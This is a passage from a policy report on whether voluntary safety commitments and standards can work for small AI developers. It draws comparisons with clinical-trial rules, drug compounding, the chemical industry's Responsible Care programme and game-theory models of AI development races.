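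These rules keep out some of the companies that most need to improve. They also create a selection effect, because participants would probably have better safety records than other manufacturers even if the appraisals achieved nothing. Medtech Insight reported that the FDA considered a separate version for struggling companies (*FDA Mulls Variant CMMI Maturity Model Program For 'Struggling' Device Companies*).

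RegDesk reports that participants can use simpler formats for some FDA submissions, such as a request to move production of an approved high-risk device to another site. This helps a company with several factories and many products, but not a start-up with one site and nothing on the market. RAPS reported that device companies commenting on the FDA's draft guidance wanted to know more about what they would gain from taking part.

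The evidence that the programme works comes mainly from its participants. MDIC's *Voluntary Improvement Program (VIP)* reports that over 86% of them thought the appraisal had benefited product quality, and over 90% had a positive experience. MDIC runs the programme, so it has an interest in good results, and companies that paid for an appraisal may be reluctant to say it was not worth the money. It would be much more convincing to compare how defects or recalls changed after the appraisal with how they changed at similar companies that did not take part.

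Evidence on how many small firms take part is limited. Medtech Insight reported that in the programme's early years, more than 20 companies had enrolled and appraisers had visited roughly 50 sites. That is more than two sites per company, which suggests many participants were fairly large.

### Written guidance and individual advice

A regulator can publish one guideline for thousands of companies, but each company then has to work out how it applies to its own product. The written guides for small AI firms have the same limitation. EMA recommends individual advice particularly for companies that know little about medicine regulation, and for innovative products that its guidelines do not cover in enough detail.

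Individual advice takes far more staff. EMA received about 620 requests for scientific advice a year between 2021 and 2025. Each request needs at least two coordinators and a peer reviewer, so a working party of up to 72 members and alternates has more than 1,800 assignments a year. Work by national assessors and other committees adds to that total.

The discounts also have to be funded. SMEs made about 142 requests a year. If all had been full requests at the proposed fee of €98,400, a 90% discount would have cost EMA about €12.6 million a year in lost fees. The true figure is probably lower because some requests cover less. EMA can charge large drug companies the full price for the same service, but a regulator with few large companies to charge would need public money. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, lets small firms pay for some applications in two equal instalments six months apart, but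 does not offer this for advice meetings about devices, according to its *Payment easements and waivers for small and medium companies*.

A company that can afford advice also needs someone who knows what to ask. Moran reported that companies often complained about not knowing this, because EMA answers specific questions and does not review the whole programme. An inexperienced company could ask about its statistical methods and overlook a badly chosen comparison treatment. EMA offers preparatory meetings for first-time applicants, which may help.

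Critics also object to the secrecy of individual advice. *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (Prescrire International, 2018) argued that a public regulator should set trial standards in detailed public guidelines instead. Confidentiality protects a company's plans from competitors, but another small company may then have to pay for an answer EMA has already given.

EMA has since reduced this problem somewhat. For medicines it finished assessing after 1 January 2019, it publishes a summary of the company's questions and its advice once the medicine is approved, and reports whether the company complied. It also uses past advice to update its guidelines, so other companies can eventually learn from it without asking.

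## When voluntary instruments changed practice, and when they did not

Journal editors got researchers to register thousands of trials within five months, while a voluntary accreditation scheme reached only about 2% of American compounding pharmacies in six years. Many of the research teams and most of the pharmacies were small, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

The table compares the four AI cases and the four medical ones. It lists trial registration separately from the reporting of results, and American drug compounding separately from Indian drug factories, because the outcomes differed. India's rules were compulsory, so they are included only for comparison.

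| Case | Who was asked | Richest and poorest | Who checked | Cost of not complying | Help on offer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 AI companies | Apple; start-ups such as Cohere | Nobody official | Bad publicity | None | Unknown, as nobody scored the companies beforehand |
| Seoul commitments | 20 AI organisations | Microsoft; start-ups such as Magic | Nobody official | Bad publicity | A nonprofit's template | 12 published a safety framework; several later weakened theirs |
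| EU code | Developers of general-purpose AI | Google; Mistral and smaller firms | The EU's AI Office | Closer questioning; fines under the AI Act | Less paperwork, possible help with testing | Most leading developers signed; effect on safety work unknown |
| AI management standards | Anyone who builds or uses AI | Amazon; firms with a few staff | Paid auditors for certificates, otherwise nobody | Sometimes a lost customer | Free guides | In Australia, large organisations had about a third of the surveyed practices, small ones slightly fewer |
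| Good Clinical Practice | Sponsors of drug trials | Global drug companies; university teams | Monitors and inspectors | Rejected data or lost funding | Little, except in countries such as Italy | Sponsors adopted it widely; non-commercial trials fell in several countries |
| Trial registration | Researchers and sponsors | Global drug companies; single research teams | Journal editors | No publication in leading journals | A free registry | Registered studies rose 73% in five months |
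| Reporting of trial results | Researchers and sponsors | Global drug companies; single research teams | Almost nobody until 2018 | Fines that the FDA did not collect; later, embarrassment | A public list of overdue trials | About half of EU trials had reported by 2018; British universities then improved |
| Drug compounding, US | Thousands of pharmacies | National suppliers; neighbourhood pharmacies | A private board, later also the FDA | Little before 2013, then the loss of bulk sales | Lower fees for small firms | Few registered, but most hospitals that buy in bulk now use those few |
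| Drug factories, India | About 10,500 plants | Exporters; very small plants | Government inspectors | Closure | Extra time and a partial refund | Some plants upgraded, others stopped production |
| European advice on drug trials | Companies developing medicines | Global drug companies; firms with under ten staff | The committee that later judges the drug | A higher risk of rejection | Large fee discounts | 50 of 79 companies with inadequate trial plans changed them as advised |

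The cases differ in several conditions at once. The journal editors had a precise rule, an easy check and control over publication, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. But the cases still show whether an instrument worked without a given condition or failed despite having it.

### Precise requirements

A precise rule helps firms that want to comply but have no specialist to interpret a vague one. After the journal editors specified what a registration had to contain, Merck almost entirely stopped replacing drug names with vague terms. Staff at British cancer trial units, by contrast, worried that they were misreading the European directive.

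Precision was not enough to get trial results reported, since non-commercial sponsors mostly missed the European guideline's clear deadline.

Precise rules also become outdated. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, warn that such rules can lead developers to tick boxes. They recommend starting with binding but general principles, supervising developers closely, and making the rules more specific as knowledge improves. Their advice assumes, among other things, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That is reasonable for OpenAI or Google, but a firm with thirty employees and no lawyer may need a checklist, even one that will be out of date in two years.

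### A good fit with the firm's role

The White House signatories scored worst on protecting model weights, though several of them had hardly any weights to protect. They scored best on marking AI-generated content. That commitment suited the companies that made audio or image models, but most of those companies already belonged to the group behind the technical standard.

Good Clinical Practice is the main counterexample. Universities followed it closely because sponsors and funders insisted, even in trials where its poor fit made compliance wasteful.

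### Outside checking

The Oxford researchers' public list of trials with overdue results took few resources to maintain and covered small sponsors as well as large ones. British universities improved their reporting after it appeared.

Inspections achieve little if nobody acts on the findings. Regulators had known about problems at the New England Compounding Center for years before the 2012 outbreak.

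Checking how well an AI developer has tested its model takes experts, and someone has to pay them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. They would compete for customers, while the government would set the results they had to achieve and could regulate them.

Competition might lower the price for small developers, but it could also reward the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield discuss this danger, citing credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning and private certifiers of medical devices as a more hopeful example. The White House accord of 2026 lets companies hire their own auditors, and press accounts of it mention no government licence for them.

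### A gatekeeper

The journal editors are the clearest example of successful gatekeepers. Hospitals later played a similar role for American drug compounders, since most hospitals that bought in bulk used only registered suppliers.

A gatekeeper such as a journal has little effect on practice if it doesn't enforce its standards. PLOS ONE asked researchers submitting animal studies to complete a reporting checklist but did not compare the checklists with their papers, and reporting barely improved.

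AI has few gatekeepers that most developers depend on, but cloud providers could be one. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the technology industry, points out that smaller AI companies rely on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing resources. These providers could require safety testing from companies that rent their chips. But they also sell AI models, so this would give them power over their own competitors. The requirement would also put the most pressure on small developers, because it would not affect companies with their own data centres.

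### A legal backstop

Of the four AI instruments, the EU code has the strongest legal backstop, but it is not yet clear how much it has changed signatories' safety work.

American factories provide better evidence. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted management-based regulations for toxic chemicals. These rules require a company to assess its own risks and write a plan to control them, much as California now requires of large AI developers. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares just over 31,000 plants and finds that toxic releases fell more at those under the new rules. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source. However, states chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may also have put other pressure on factories.

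American law requires sponsors to report clinical trial results, but without enforcement they posted most results late or not at all. British universities improved their reporting without any new law, though under pressure from Parliament, which could have passed one.

### Practical help for weak firms

Italy and Britain both had to apply the European directive on clinical trials. Applications to run non-commercial trials rose in Italy, which supported independent research with a levy on drug companies, and fell sharply in Britain. Other national differences contributed, but the Italian case is the best evidence that support can outweigh the burden of a demanding rule.

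Some organisations need information more than money. A university that did not know which of its trials were overdue, for example, may have benefited more from a list of them than from a grant.

Free advice does less when the work itself is expensive. METR's template for safety frameworks, for example, pays for none of the tests.

### Responsible Care and the selection effect

The chemical industry provides a rare comparison between members and non-members of a voluntary scheme over a decade. The American trade association for chemical manufacturers created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

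Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste continually but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which did not require outside verification and had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's reported emissions of 246 chemicals from a government database and weighted them by toxicity. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 were members by 1996.

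The companies that joined polluted more than others of their size and type. They were also larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. A polluting company had more to gain from the programme's reputation, and after an accident could point to its membership as evidence that it had not been careless. The opposite selection effect probably raised the scores of the first White House signatories, whose business already suited the commitments.

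Membership did not seem to make companies cleaner. From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their emissions relative to similar plants more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years.

They also checked whether companies cut emissions faster after the programme began. The table gives the change in the yearly rate of reduction, calculated from their results.

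| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 points faster | 1.7 points faster |
| Companies, each compared with itself | 11.9 points faster | 1.1 points faster |
| Plants | 13.1 points faster | 5.7 points faster |
| Plants, each compared with itself | 19.3 points faster | 10.7 points faster |

King and Lenox conclude that the programme's members improved no faster than before. The company figures support this, but in the plant figures members do seem to have sped up, though by less than non-members. Either way, members fell behind while the whole industry cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

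The study has other weaknesses. Its models explain less than 7% of the variation in improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The codes were also meant to improve things that emissions don't measure, such as accident prevention, and members may have made more progress there.

Larger companies generally cut their emissions faster, which King and Lenox attribute to economies of scale. This fits the idea that small firms have less capacity. It also makes the members' record look worse, because members were larger than average.

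*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two problems that could explain why the programme failed: adverse selection, in which poor performers join a scheme for cover, and moral hazard, in which members stop trying because nobody can see what they do. Both could affect an AI code. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code and still received an F in the AI Safety Index a year later.

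Later research mostly confirms the disappointing result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They tried to remove the selection effect by using factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not otherwise have affected its pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite this study and King and Lenox's as evidence that participation led to worse environmental outcomes, but they also list several studies in which other voluntary programmes reduced pollution.

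The chemical industry responded to its critics by replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members also needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on members' emissions. This is the strongest evidence against relying on outside checks alone. A certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without requiring it to pollute less. ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI also confirms that a company has a management system.

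The trade association's own figures are mixed. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%. The number of plants reporting those pollutants rose by 14%, which may explain the increase. The figures do not compare members with non-members.

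King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body of American nuclear companies. The institute has twice shown its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. It probably helped that nuclear companies were few and faced little competition. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the more effective schemes tend to have outside pressure or the threat of regulation, impartial evaluation, and a way to revise their rules.

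### A game in which developers can pledge safety

Responsible Care had almost no punishment for members that broke its codes. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used game theory to ask what would happen if AI developers could punish a broken pledge. In their model, two developers race to build a dominant AI system, and in each round they either follow safety precautions or ignore them. The main quantities, with the values used for most results, are:

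- *c* = 1, the cost of precautions in each round
- *b* = 4, the income from AI products in each round, which the two developers share in proportion to their speed
- *s* = 1.5, the speed of an unsafe developer, compared with 1 for a safe one
- *W* = 100, the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish
- *B* = 10,000, the prize for finishing first, which the developers share if they tie
- *p*, the probability that a developer that always ignores safety has a disaster and loses everything it earned.

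If *p* is 60%, the average payoffs per round are:

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Each developer earns more by ignoring safety, whatever its rival does. But if both ignore it, they earn 31 each, less than the 51 they would have earned by both being careful. When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, this conflict arises roughly if

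1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, that means a risk between 33% and 78%. Below this range, both developers do better by taking risks, because speed is worth more than the expected loss. Above it, the risk is high enough that they are careful without a pledge.

Han and colleagues then let developers agree in advance to be safe. A pledge takes effect only if both agree, and it carries a small cost. If one developer breaks it, the other can slow the offender down but also loses some speed itself. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategy earned the most:

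- pledge and keep the pledge, but never punish a rival that breaks it
- pledge, keep the pledge and punish a rival that breaks it
- pledge and then cheat
- refuse to pledge but act safely anyway
- refuse to pledge and ignore safety.

When the risk was low, most developers refused to pledge and ignored safety. When the risk was in the lower part of the 33–78% range, most pledged, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher risks, most acted safely without a pledge. When punishing a rival slowed the punisher as much as the offender, pledges worked less well and some cheats survived. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results.

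The pledges work because developers that would keep a pledge ignore safety when their rival refuses to make one. A developer that refuses therefore earns 31 instead of 61, and would do better to pledge. Several AI companies have put a milder version of this threat in their safety frameworks, which let them relax safeguards if competitors lack equivalent ones.

This is also where the model is least convincing as a guide to public policy, because Han and colleagues assume that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed the public, two developers that ignored safety to punish each other would endanger everyone else, and risk-taking could be harmful even when the developers gained from it.

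All the developers in the model have the same costs, speeds and prize, so it cannot show whether a pledge works between Google and a firm with thirty employees. Doubling *c* would reduce the payoff for two safe developers only from 51 to 50, so the direct cost of safety hardly matters here, but the delay matters much more. A small firm with few specialists might lose more time to safety work than a large one, and would then be more tempted to skip it. It might also be unable to punish a much larger rival.

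The White House and Seoul commitments had no formal punishment, so the model gives little reason to expect much from them. Han and colleagues acknowledge in the version published in 2022 that pledges backed by sanctions go beyond the usual idea of soft law and come closer to legally enforced regulation.

### Falling behind in an experiment

People do not always behave like the developers in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

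The researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would make fewer unsafe choices, but the results supported neither prediction. Players instead seemed to react to each other. In the fullest analysis, of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one and the two were level.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just chosen safely, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafely next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen unsafely themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after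 their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

If the pattern is real, a small developer might cut corners on safety because it is behind its competitors, even if it could afford to be careful. Money for safety testing would not remove that motive, but a pledge by the leading companies might, if the small developer could see that they were keeping it.

### Developers with unequal positions

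*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) added a kind of inequality to the race model but did not include pledges. In the original model, every developer competes with every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed up to about 1,000 simulated developers in networks where most had only a few rivals and a small number, called hubs, had many. Each developer followed one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe, and could copy the strategy of a more successful rival.

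In short races, unsafe behaviour was less common when the number of rivals varied than when everyone had the same number. Hubs, the participants with the most rivals, tended to be safe, and their rivals copied them. Regulation was still needed, but over a narrower range of risks.

The researchers then forced some hubs to be safe whatever their rivals did. A few such hubs made much of the population safer. In very long races, forcing only the best-connected developer to be safe was enough to make everyone safe in most simulations. This could also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers as a group.

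These results seem to favour strict duties for a few leading companies, but they depend on adding up each developer's winnings from all its races. A hub competes in more races, so it looks more successful and others copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues instead divided each developer's winnings by its number of rivals, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

A hub also differs from a rich company, because every developer in the simulations paid the same for safety and gained the same speed by ignoring it. The simulations therefore model unequal influence, but do not show what happens when some developers cannot afford precautions that others can.

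### Lighter duties or equal duties with support

The case for lighter duties is that many safety costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small firm's budget, and strict rules could leave the market to a few large companies. Clinical research gives this concern some support. After the European directive took effect, large and medium-sized companies ran more trials, but small ones did not.

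The case for equal duties is that a small developer such as Z.ai can release a dangerous model. If someone uses that model to attack a hospital, the damage does not depend on how many safety engineers the developer has.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different duties. The EU code gets this division roughly right by giving small developers relief from some paperwork and committees but not from testing for dangerous capabilities.

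Equal testing duties without support could still force small developers out of the market. Suppose specialist testing costs $500,000 for each dangerous model. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI and Anthropic, at their reported revenues of $40 billion and $65 billion, would raise about $105 million a year, enough to test 210 models. Few small developers build models that need such tests, so the total cost would probably be much lower. Italy's levy on drug companies is a precedent, although the large AI companies would object to subsidising their competitors.

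Governments could also pay for tools that many firms share. The AI Now Institute suggests that investing in systems to record and control changes to AI software would reduce the burden on smaller companies. It also warns that start-ups may fear larger rivals will exploit their disclosures about unfinished products. A regulator could partly address this concern by publishing its own assessment instead of the company's documents.

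Setting different safety standards for companies that depend on each other can have unexpected effects. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a game in which a regulator sets minimum safety investments for a generalist and a specialist developer. Badly chosen minimums can leave the technology less safe than no regulation would, while well-targeted ones can make it safer and both developers better off. The game does not show how often either result would occur in practice, but it is a reason to consider how a lighter duty for one company affects what the other does.

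Support helps only if someone delivers it. If the EU's AI Office is too busy to help with outside testing, a small signatory must meet the same duty as Google with only its own budget.

### Where the medical comparison fails

Medicines regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug, so even their non-binding advice has considerable force. A company that ignores it risks losing years of work. An AI developer can usually release a model without anyone's approval. Han and colleagues make the same point about vaccines, noting that the winner of a vaccine race earns little until a regulator approves the product, whereas the winner of an AI race can mostly just start selling.

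The European agency's success with trial advice is therefore a poor guide to what an AI regulator could achieve by offering advice. Trial registration is a better comparison because the journal editors did not depend on drug licensing, and universities registered trials even when they had nothing to sell.

Drug factories and trial sites also have established inspectors. The inspectors often failed, as the compounding cases show, but they had a written standard and the power to enter buildings. Governments began giving regulators comparable powers over general-purpose AI only in the last few years, and few people have the skills to use them.

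Medicine also has more settled tests than AI. The AI Now Institute argues that a drug regulator can judge whether a medicine works by an agreed end point, such as survival after five years. The makers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims that specific. A system that performs well in a laboratory may fail in a hospital or a courtroom, and its behaviour can be hard to predict or explain. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still new. A small AI developer may therefore have no proven test to copy, unlike a small drug maker checking a solvent for contamination.

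Doctors and insurers provide another check on medicines. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug that harms patients, and they have a professional duty to act in their patients' interest. AI has few equivalent checks. The AI Now Institute adds that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people who do not know about it and could not easily object.

The greatest difference between AI and medicine may be that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, because anyone may have made copies. The developer can release a safer version, but it cannot make people use it. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, can recall a bad batch from the pharmacies that still have it. Checks after release are therefore a weaker substitute for checks before release in AI than in medicine, particularly for small developers whose business depends on open models.

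Supporters of the comparison can reply that medicines did not always have these safeguards either. Davies and Smakman found that British regulatory systems developed gradually in response to growing harm. They also see similarities with AI, including complex products that outsiders struggle to understand and a few powerful companies. They recommend monitoring AI systems after release, since new data can change the systems' behaviour, but admit that some established regulators have done this badly.

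AI law has begun to add some of what medicine has, including new powers for the European Commission and mandatory incident reporting in California and New York. These laws give voluntary codes a firmer legal backstop than they had in 2023.

None of them requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which works well when customers use it through the developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, the order can stop further official downloads but cannot retrieve copies people already have.
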